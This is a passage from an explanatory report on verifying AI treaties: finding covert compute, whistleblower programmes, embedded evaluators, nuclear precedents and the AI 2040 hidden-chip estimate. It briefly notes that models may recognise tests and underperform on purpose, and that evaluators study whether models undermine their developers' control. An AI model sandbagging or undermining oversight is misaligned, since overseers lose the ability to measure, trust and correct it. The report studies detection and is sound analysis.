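Finding the chips might not prove a violation. Under MIRI's draft, an owner may keep 16 H100s without registering them, and about 116,000 American commercial buildings already contain some kind of data-centre room. Rahman points out that a regulator who found one site might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger training run. The regulator would need evidence of what the chips had computed or which other sites they had communicated with. Parshall's formula gives the chance of reaching a covert site, so the chance of proving a violation is lower.

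An off-grid site with its own generator would not appear in any utility's records either, and Parshall leaves such sites for later research. A training site could also be hidden at a large factory that has its own power plant. About fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to conceal 20,000 H100s, and about half of them generate their own. But since there are only about fifty, an agency could inspect them all and compare their fuel use with what they produce.

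The estimates of possible hosts apply only to the United States and rely heavily on a 2018 survey. A country with fewer large businesses would have fewer possible hosts to inspect. Where smart meters are rare, inspectors would have less information to narrow the search.

Privacy law could limit the search even where the data exist. Hourly meter readings can show when people are at home or a business is busy, and the lists that Sacramento's utility gave to police led to a lawsuit. Parshall argues that American law protects commercial customers less than it protects households, and that officials can obtain administrative warrants to inspect businesses. Utilities could also calculate load factors themselves and give the agency only the addresses with unusual ones. Random visits would still affect thousands of businesses that nobody suspected.

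### Why a state would be harder to catch

Parshall's results apply to a government searching its own territory with meter data it can trust. If the government were running the covert project, it could order the utility to change the readings on both the feeder and the customers' meters so that no energy appeared to be missing. It could also put the chips on military bases and in ministries, where it wouldn't need to persuade anyone to host them. Other countries could not read the meters themselves, and their satellites can't pick out a site with 16 chips.

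Foreign inspectors would also get far fewer visits. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. At that rate, inspectors could make 36 random visits in two years, which would give them about a 2% chance of finding any of 131 covert sites among 235,000 possible hosts. They would need intelligence about which buildings to inspect.

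Rahman has rated how well various measures would work against distributed training. The ratings are one researcher's judgement and don't come from tests.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections of suspected sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
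| Registration limit based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Monitoring internet traffic rates poorly because most of it is encrypted and the sites need no more bandwidth than many households have. A chip register rates best overall, because distributed training wastes some compute and so needs more chips than training in a single data centre. But it rates only "medium" against states, and it would miss chips that a government had set aside before the register began.

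## Learning of secret work from people

Foreign inspectors who can make only a few dozen visits need someone to tell them where to go. The people who build, supply or run a secret project know where it is, and some know about work that sensors would miss completely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight H100s fit in one standard server, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

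A team trying to advance frontier AI could do its early work in an ordinary office, and perhaps only the people there would know. Engineers report that many ideas work in small tests and then fail at scale, so the team would eventually need more chips, and its larger experiments would leave more of a trace.

### Who would know

Baker and colleagues list the people who would have information about each kind of violation.

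| Violation | People who would know something |
|---|---|
| False description of a declared job | Researchers and engineers on the job, the officials who ordered the deception, anyone who tampered with monitoring equipment |
| Undeclared job on known chips | The same people, and the staff who manage the cluster |
| Hidden data centre | The same people, and builders, guards, maintenance crews, chip and power suppliers, and finance and legal staff |

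A hidden data centre is the hardest of these for sensors to find, but it involves the most people. Even the research teams are large. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Cheating the technical checks also requires specialists. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students. An agency could contact most of the leading ones and ask whether anyone had tried to recruit them.

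### Whistleblower programmes

An anonymous web form is enough for an employee whom nobody is watching. It is much less use in a state that films its researchers and controls their computers, because encryption doesn't protect a message that someone reads over the sender's shoulder. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular meetings in person:

1. The state periodically sends relevant employees to an office near their workplace that the agency has secured. Everyone goes, and every visit lasts equally long, so a visit reveals nothing about who talked.
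2. The employee reads the employer's declarations about his or her own work on a computer in the office. A guard from each side stays in the room but can't see the screen.
3. The agency takes a hash of the declarations, to confirm that the employee saw the same version the agency received.
4. The employee tells the agency in private whether the declarations are true. Employees may describe a violation and where to look for evidence, but may not hand over model weights, data or code.
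5. The agency checks any accusation independently before it pays a reward, which discourages people from inventing one.

The state could send impostors or leave people out when it sends staff for questioning. The agency can compare the group with published papers and social media, question people about the jobs they supposedly do, and check whether the number of staff is normal for such a project. Impostors could also report the deception. But a fully covert project has no declared staff to send, so the agency would have to hear about it from someone outside, such as a supplier or a former colleague. Sending everyone is impractical at companies like TSMC and Amazon's cloud division, which have around 100,000 employees each.

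The usual model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the three received $83 million. An AI agency might need its own reward fund, since a government caught running a secret project may never pay a fine.

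An informant in a hostile state may need asylum as well as money, because they could be imprisoned for informing. Scher would extend asylum to the informant's family. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also covers asylum, and they note that governments may have to agree explicitly that punishment for AI whistleblowing counts as persecution.

### Whistleblower law and the OpenAI cases

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal law that protects warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Other federal laws protect reports of particular offences, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. So an engineer who warns about a dangerous but legal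 model may have no protection.

California's SB 53 covers AI developers, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that it protects safety warnings only when the risk meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still a bill, would give AI workers at private companies the broader federal standard. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, and Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill that would also cover contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the original bill could leave out outside evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state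 AI laws.

The European Union's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, such as a company concealing a model it was obliged to report. These protections are less help to someone who exposes a purely military project, because the Act does not cover such projects.

Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when what they would report is legal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter objecting to such agreements.

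Two years later, insiders had specific information about a monitoring failure. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which OpenAI staff worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) describes a letter in which twenty members of Congress wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Other staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

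The warnings stayed inside the company, so they didn't help outsiders prevent the break-in. OpenAI didn't mention them when it answered questions from Congress on 31 August. The public learned of them from the press in late September.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers after it reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages to a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while the three deny exceeding their job mandates. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), written by three people who support whistleblowers, points out that one of the fired researchers had been a contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders cannot yet tell whose account is right, but either way, other employees have learned that messaging a safety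 group can get them fired.

### Interviews and lie detection

Interviews can also expose secret work when staff don't intend to reveal it. If a site's managers declare that a cluster only serves customers, inspectors can ask several engineers separately what they worked on last month and compare their answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of rule, including those about chip production.

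Staff can rehearse a story before interviews, although a large group may struggle to keep it consistent under detailed questions. Scher suggests that researchers' own government could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. This would protect honest researchers from foreign pressure but silence any who wanted to report their government.

Lie detectors would be a poor substitute for checking people's answers. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but a 2003 review by the US National Research Council found that research had not shown them to be reliable for screening. Even a much better test would do badly when few people are guilty. Suppose 20 of 10,000 researchers work on a covert project, and a test is right 90% of the time for both liars and honest people. It would flag 18 of the 20, along with 998 innocent researchers, so fewer than 2%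 of the people it flagged would be guilty.

Scher would still fund research into lie detection, arguing that even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Their caution seems right, since an agency would have to investigate about 56 people for each real participant it found, and a repressive government could use the detectors on dissidents.

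### Auditors inside companies

An auditor who works at a company every day can notice things that an occasional visitor would miss, such as a team that never discusses its work or a chip budget that doesn't match any known project. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, though for a different purpose. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it can't publish some of the relevant evidence, including details of compute and training, so evaluators have to examine it in private.

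OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the agreements. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine the company's control over them. The six will have limited access, but they may tell the public what the limits are. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they don't provide the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

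Evaluators are of little use if the company they evaluate controls what they write. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, and that companies neither own them nor tie their pay to what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that even independent evaluators may achieve little if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

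All these evaluators judge the risks of models the company has told them about. A treaty auditor would also need the right to ask about any team, budget or building, but would still learn nothing about a project that the company's staff had never heard of.

### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can investigate a suspect without its permission by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and breaking into computers. According to Scher, agencies can watch known AI laboratories fairly easily by following their hiring and chip rentals, but an unknown project is harder to find than a secret weapons programme because AI research needs few chips and little other equipment.

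Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, much as they already report suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. A covert project could try to avoid being reported by buying through shell companies.

Public information can also help detect secret work. The IAEA already collects scientific papers to look for undeclared nuclear work. Some researchers who reject an AI agreement might publish their results or hold meetings openly, but a disciplined government project would do neither.

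The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the United States and China each run a verification effort based on its own intelligence services. It also borrows from older arms-control treaties in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Baker and colleagues think smaller countries could rely on the two rivals to watch each other, though those countries would find the evidence hard to check. The intelligence services also might not share what they know with an international agency.

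### Checking declared organisations

Scher catalogues 28 measures for enforcing limits on AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves capable of forbidden research, five for checking known chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher ranks the measures within each group by informally weighing their costs and benefits.

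Ways to detect covert projects include whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations. Warrants could be useful because researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments. In a sting, investigators might pose as a covert project to see who would join or rent it chips.

Declared organisations, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, are easier to monitor because inspectors know where they are and can demand access.

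| Measure | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of all code | Flags new training methods without showing the code to a person | Inspectors must confirm that the review covers everything and that nobody has tricked the AI |
| Resident auditors | Daily contact with staff | Companies may find them hard to accept |
| Monitoring software on work devices | A record of what researchers do | Staff can switch to personal devices |
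| Research plans filed in advance | Makes it harder to call a violation an accident | Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead |
| Statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions | Cheap, and makes individuals accountable | Ineffective against a highly competent cheat |

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective measures against covert projects, and automated review of code and of AI use the best for declared organisations. A third measure, inspecting training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, could help with both. A covert team might invent a method on a few hidden chips but need a large declared cluster to make full use of it. Inspectors could detect the method there, unless the team had enough hidden chips to avoid using the declared cluster.

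### Capability gains that known methods don't explain

Inspectors can also look for signs of forbidden research in the capabilities of new models. If an agreement freezes both training compute and methods, new models should stop improving, so any improvement suggests that somebody has broken one of the rules.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained with 10^24 FLOP and approved methods solve about 40% of a set of test problems, and that solving 60% takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A company then declares that it trained a new model with 10^24 FLOP, and the model solves 60%. The company may have hidden four-fifths of its training compute, or found a method that is five times as efficient. It could also have trained the model on the test problems, which would raise the score without making the model more capable. Inspectors would have to examine the training records to find out which happened.

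Scher treats a surprising score only as a reason to investigate, because a model's abilities are hard to predict. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and might do worse on purpose. The method requires access to the model, so it can't expose a project that keeps its models entirely secret.

### The chance that an insider talks

A simple model shows why large secret projects are risky for their operators. If each of n insiders has an independent chance p of exposing the project in a given year, then:

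chance of exposure within a year = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For 500 people with a 0.5% chance each, that is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. The table gives the result for other numbers.

| Insiders | p = 0.05% | p = 0.5% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 100 | 5% | 39% | 87% |
| 500 | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured p for AI projects. Insiders have exposed some past weapons programmes by defecting or leaking, but they lived under different governments and took different risks. The middle column is therefore an illustration, and the left column may be more accurate for staff a security service has chosen for their loyalty.

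The value of n is just as uncertain, because many people on a secret project don't know what it is for. An electrician may think the building is an ordinary data centre, and an engineer may believe the agency has approved the work. If each person who knows that the project breaks the agreement has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure falls from 92% if all 500 know to 14% if only 30 do. Baker and colleagues would let employees compare declarations with their own work partly for this reason, so that people can report discrepancies without knowing they have seen a violation.

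Assuming that people decide independently whether to talk can give the wrong chance of exposure, even when the average chance of a person talking is right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government has frightened everyone into silence, and a 50% chance that each person has a 1% chance of talking. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of exposure is only about 50%, because all 500 people stay silent in the first case, and adding staff would barely raise it.

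The project may also finish before anyone reveals it. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s, and at the same yearly rate, 500 people would have only an 18% chance of exposing it in that time. They would have months longer if they knew during construction what the site was for.

Automation could further reduce the number of insiders. Scher expects AI systems to do much of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. If they replaced all but 20 of the 500 people, and each remaining person had a 0.5% chance of exposing the project, the overall chance of exposure would drop to 10%. Scher points out that a covert project would then need only chips and a capable model instead of a team of rare experts.

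Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, including leaders and the staff who maintain the data centre. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A covert project could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and might disclose it.

### Civil liberties

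Many of these measures would give governments new ways to watch people who have done nothing wrong. Scher warns that officials could use them for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or to expand surveillance. Baker and colleagues also worry about stolen secrets and about concentrating too much information and power in one place.

They mainly respond by proposing limits on what inspectors can learn. Interviews can be limited to questions that both sides agreed on in advance, and the employer can ask its staff afterwards whether the inspectors went beyond them. Software that reviews code can be designed to report only suspected violations. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country approve searches. These limits help when the government running the system wants to respect them, but give little protection against one that ignores its own courts.

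Limits on research also restrict what people may publish. Scher's list includes reviewing some papers before publication, and cites the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by default. AI researchers often share their code openly, so a similar rule would disrupt far more ordinary work than the nuclear law does, and a badly written one would stop harmless research.

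The objections are much weaker against whistleblower programmes, because an employee can attend the meeting and say nothing. Such programmes also need no new technology. Monitoring researchers' computers or trying to trap researchers in stings is harder to justify, and Scher acknowledges that some of the measures may prove undesirable on closer inspection.

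## How much a determined government could hide

Governments have run large secret weapons programmes in breach of treaties they had signed. Inspectors and historians have since documented several, and three of these give some idea of how long a state with money, police and loyal staff can hide its work from outsiders.

### Iraq's enrichment programme

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it accepted regular IAEA inspections. After Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion.

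Part of the work took place at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year, but they saw only the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and engineers worked on enrichment in other buildings. Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of the programme too. When the air war began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty. Iraq had also chosen an enrichment method that few analysts were looking for, electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient.

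The programme stayed hidden for about ten years, until Iraq's defeat in the war exposed it. The ceasefire terms let inspectors go almost anywhere, and a defector described the equipment. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work days later.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that gives inspectors access to many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains, they can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. If the samples don't settle the matter, the inspectors may look around and measure radiation. But each state decides whether to sign the protocol, and a state that has signed may still say it can't provide access, as long as it tries to satisfy the inspectors another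 way.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis. Six years passed between Iraq's admission and the protocol. An AI agency would need to respond faster, because if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, that compute would fall about 700-fold in six years.

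### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, which appeared to make vaccines and other medicines but secretly developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax and plague.

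Outsiders got their first strong clue about the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether that was true. Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

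The discovery barely changed the inspection rules. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits soon stopped and never included Russia's military laboratories. Negotiations over an inspection system for the convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has no inspectors.

The Soviet case gives little reason to expect insiders to reveal secret work. If 30,000 people worked on the programme for fifteen years before Pasechnik left, there was one decisive defection in 450,000 person-years, a yearly rate of about 0.0002% per person. At that rate, a covert AI project with 500 staff would have about a 1% chance of exposure in ten years. The rate was higher among people who understood the programme, because many employees knew only their own part. The Soviet Union also kept most of its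 citizens from leaving the country, which few governments do today.

Biopreparat is in one respect a closer precedent for AI than Iraq's enrichment plants are, because much of its equipment had civilian uses. A fermenter can produce vaccine or anthrax, just as a data centre can serve customers or train a forbidden model.

### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant with underground halls at Natanz. Construction had been under way for about two years. Iran argued that it had broken no rule by not disclosing the plant, since its agreement with the IAEA did not require it to describe a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

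On the visits that followed, inspectors uncovered much older violations. Iran had been working on enrichment for about 18 years and had tested centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, without telling the IAEA. It had renovated one workshop before letting inspectors take samples there, but they still found particles of enriched uranium.

In 2003 Iran agreed to report new nuclear sites as soon as it decided to build them. It withdrew from the agreement in 2007, but the IAEA did not accept the withdrawal. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Four days later the United States, Britain and France announced that they had known about the site for some time. Inspectors had been unaware of it for at least two years.

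Under a 2015 agreement, Iran let inspectors monitor its uranium mills and its production of centrifuge parts as well as its enrichment plants. A hidden enrichment plant would have needed hidden supplies of uranium and centrifuge parts. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021.

Inspectors did not discover Natanz or Fordow on their own. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* concludes that the IAEA relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspicious sites, and that it has no comprehensive method of its own for finding undeclared ones. An agency monitoring AI without such help would probably do worse, because it would be looking for buildings with fewer distinctive features.

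### Programmes nobody has found

All three programmes are known because somebody exposed them. A programme that stayed hidden would be missing from the record, so the known cases make concealment look harder than it is. South Africa built six nuclear bombs. Foreign governments had strong suspicions, but the public learned the details only in 1993, when President de Klerk announced that the country had already dismantled them. South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built the bombs, but its history shows that a government can finish such a project and choose when to reveal it.

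The record of nuclear inspections is encouraging. Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to a count cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and none is known to have acquired them before leaving it. There is much less evidence about the Additional Protocol. As of 2023, no state was known to have tried to build or run a secret enrichment plant while under it. Perhaps the protocol deters cheating, but so few states have tested it that nobody can tell how often it would catch a determined one.

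### Chips compared with enriched uranium

Nuclear monitors concentrate on enrichment because the last step, assembling a weapon, is hard to detect. Allison and Herzog note that a weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory, whereas producing the fissile material needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. Similarly, new AI methods can come from an ordinary office, but frontier training needs chips made in a few factories.

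There is also precedent for countries declaring sensitive sites. Nearly every country tells inspectors where its nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declaring a data centre's location seems less intrusive.

AI projects leave much weaker physical evidence than nuclear programs do. Uranium emits radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can find after the equipment is gone, as they did in Iran. If an operator removed the chips from a building before a visit, inspectors might find heavy cables and cooling pipes, but no residue showing what the chips had computed.

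Quantities of AI chips are also harder to control than quantities of enriched uranium. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. Critics think a weapon could need as little as an eighth of that, but the amount doesn't fall every year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability does. Most enriched uranium is also in a limited number of facilities, while millions of AI chips have ordinary commercial uses. If inspectors located 99.9% of a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 200,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days.

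A government that had trained a dangerous model could also store copies in several places, so seizing the data centre would not remove them. Nuclear weapons can't be copied this way, and a government that had used up its secret uranium would have to enrich more to build another.

Governments may also find it harder to agree on whether an AI advance is dangerous. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts missile launches, which radar can detect, with dangerous advances in AI, which might be apparent only to experts who often disagree. A state could therefore face little risk of retaliation even after others noticed part of what it was doing.

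### The estimate in *AI 2040*

The most detailed published estimate of hidden compute is part of Plan A, a proposed US–China agreement that would make AI research public. AI Futures Project presents the plan in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both could audit.

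Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two governments would find most existing chips in very large data centres and trace the rest through manufacturers' customer records.

The group then estimates what China could keep back. A reader quotes the result in the discussion under AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*: between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with an 80% interval. Several conditions apply:

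- China begins diverting chips one year before the deal and does it competently.
- The United States carries out the plan's policies competently.
- The share refers to the world's compute on the day the deal begins.
- The United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, although it may have strong suspicions.

Changing these conditions could change the answer substantially. A government that expected a deal could start three years early and buy more chips, and a distracted American administration could miss shipments that a competent one would catch. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate is that the compute smuggled into China through 2025 equalled about 3% of the world total in early 2026. However, smugglers had several years to move those chips, and many of the chips may now be in data centres that inspectors could easily find.

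The same reader gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. According to a reply in the discussion, this is the amount "before accounting for detection", so it is not the middle of the 0.1% to 1.4% interval, which counts only what China could obtain without being clearly caught. The scenario's branch with a covert project assumes about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

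The table shows what these amounts could do. The last column assumes that algorithms have become ten times as efficient, so a model that once took 10^27 FLOP to train now takes 10^26.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Origin of the figure | Share of 200 million | Time for 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilization | Time for an equally capable model with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Bottom of the interval | 0.1% | 146 days | 15 days |
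| 500,000 | Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 59 days | 6 days |
| 1.5 million | Median before detection | 0.75% | 20 days | 2 days |
| 2.8 million | Top of the interval | 1.4% | 10 days | 1 day |

Even the loosest training bans currently proposed start at 10^27 FLOP. A covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the world's compute, could reach that in three weeks.

A secret training run on 1.5 million H100s would be difficult to hide in one place, since the chips would draw between 1.5 and 2 gigawatts. To keep each site near the size at which satellite searches become unreliable, China would need about 150 sites with 10,000 chips each. Based on Epoch AI's trend for distributed training, 150 sites would need about 2.7 times as much compute as one, so the run would take about 50 days. More efficient chips would reduce the number of sites, but China would still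 have to supply, staff and conceal dozens of them.

Astral Codex Ten gives a slightly different figure, with 98.5% of chips found and 1.5% hidden. That is just above the top of the quoted interval, and would be 3 million H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million. The date of the deal matters more than this difference. If an agreement had begun in early 2026, when the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, 0.1% to 1.4% would have been only 20,000 to 280,000, a tenth of what a government could hide with the same share three years later.

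### Whether a small share would be enough

The authors' main reason for thinking that Plan A could survive cheating is that research with little compute is slow. They are most concerned about an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration that could follow once AI systems take over AI research. Their best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make it six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for larger cuts, it would be:

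slowdown = (compute of a leading company ÷ compute of the covert project)^0.78

The paper predicts that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. By this formula, its progress would be about 14 times slower, with a range of 6 to 22 times. An intelligence explosion that would take a leading company one year would take the covert project about 14 years. That fits Astral Codex Ten's account, in which hidden chips would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

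The calculation relies heavily on the 0.78, which comes from the authors' judgement about how much research speed depends on compute. They say most of their uncertainty here comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. At the low end of their interval, the project would need only about six years.

Critics mostly object that the covert project would not have to make its own discoveries, because Plan A would publish everyone else's. The scenario concedes the danger in an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. The scenario says this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project, in a passage quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* In the story, Washington and Beijing agree to ban the method, but the early results are already public.

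One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement expects researchers to discover and publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI would need only modest hardware. The commenter would restrict publication, much as the United States restricts information about nuclear weapons.

The paper replies that the plan already limits algorithmic progress through regulation and lets AI improve mainly through larger amounts of monitored compute, which a covert project can't copy. If the monitored stock doubled every year while the hidden one stayed at 1.5 million chips, the hidden share would fall from 0.75% to about 0.02% in five years. This is a good answer if the danger is one country getting ahead of the others, but a poor one if some level of AI is dangerous whatever anyone else has, because the hidden chips can do the same amount of computing however many the rest of the world adds.

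If American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories but kept the results from the public, both governments would learn of any very efficient method the laboratories found. Another participant in the discussion points out that each could then use it secretly on its own hidden chips. Restricting publication would keep the method from companies and smaller states, but do little to stop the two governments most able to hide a large project from using it.

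A covert team could also rediscover a forbidden method, or copy capabilities without knowing how the original developer achieved them. It could do this by stealing a model's weights or by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In its list of further research, AI Futures Project asks for better ways to limit what a project could gain from distillation and for early evidence on whether weight theft is preventable. A project with stolen weights could skip some of the slow years of research in the group's calculation.

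Some critics would prefer a world with fewer chips. One proposes dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, so that nobody could race ahead if an agreement collapsed. Proponents of Plan A take the idea seriously but answer that a hidden cluster would then matter more. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be far behind the monitored companies under Plan A, but after a worldwide shutdown it might be the most advanced in the world. If it improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold over a decade, it could be close to automating AI research while everyone else was still negotiating.

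The same critic expects hidden chips to wear out after about five years of use. If half of them failed every five years, a stock of 1.5 million would fall to 375,000 in ten, and a tracked supply chain would make replacements hard to get. These losses would weaken a project that needed 14 years much more than one that needed six. An operator could store some of its chips as spares, but this would slow progress in the early years.

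Espionage would continue throughout. The critic puts the chance of it uncovering a covert project above 70%, but gives no data for that figure, and the Soviet programme is a reason to doubt it. The authors are also optimistic about later detection, partly because they expect better lie detectors and new ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data. Neither technology is ready for that use, and lie detectors have a poor record.

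The authors say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they still have "substantial uncertainty". Their best guess is that there is about a 10% chance that such a project would produce AI better than the top human experts, undetected, before 2040. They think the deal is much more likely to fail openly. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites their estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

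## Judging a suspicion and acting on it

Few signs of a covert project will be conclusive. A warehouse that stays warm all night could contain 10,000 chips or a bakery, so an agency has to decide how hard to look and what it may do before it is sure. Much of the technical work on verification does not address these decisions. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at detection and do not specify a response.

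### From first signal to penalty

Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe steps for responding to ambiguous evidence, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for some of them. The invented warehouse case shows how the steps and deadlines could work together.

The agency first asks the government what the building is for. Under the draft treaty, the government has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days.

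If the government replies that the warehouse is a bakery, the agency looks for flour deliveries, requests electricity records and studies older satellite images. At a declared data centre, it reruns more jobs or interviews more staff than usual. These investigations are expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep their records in order.

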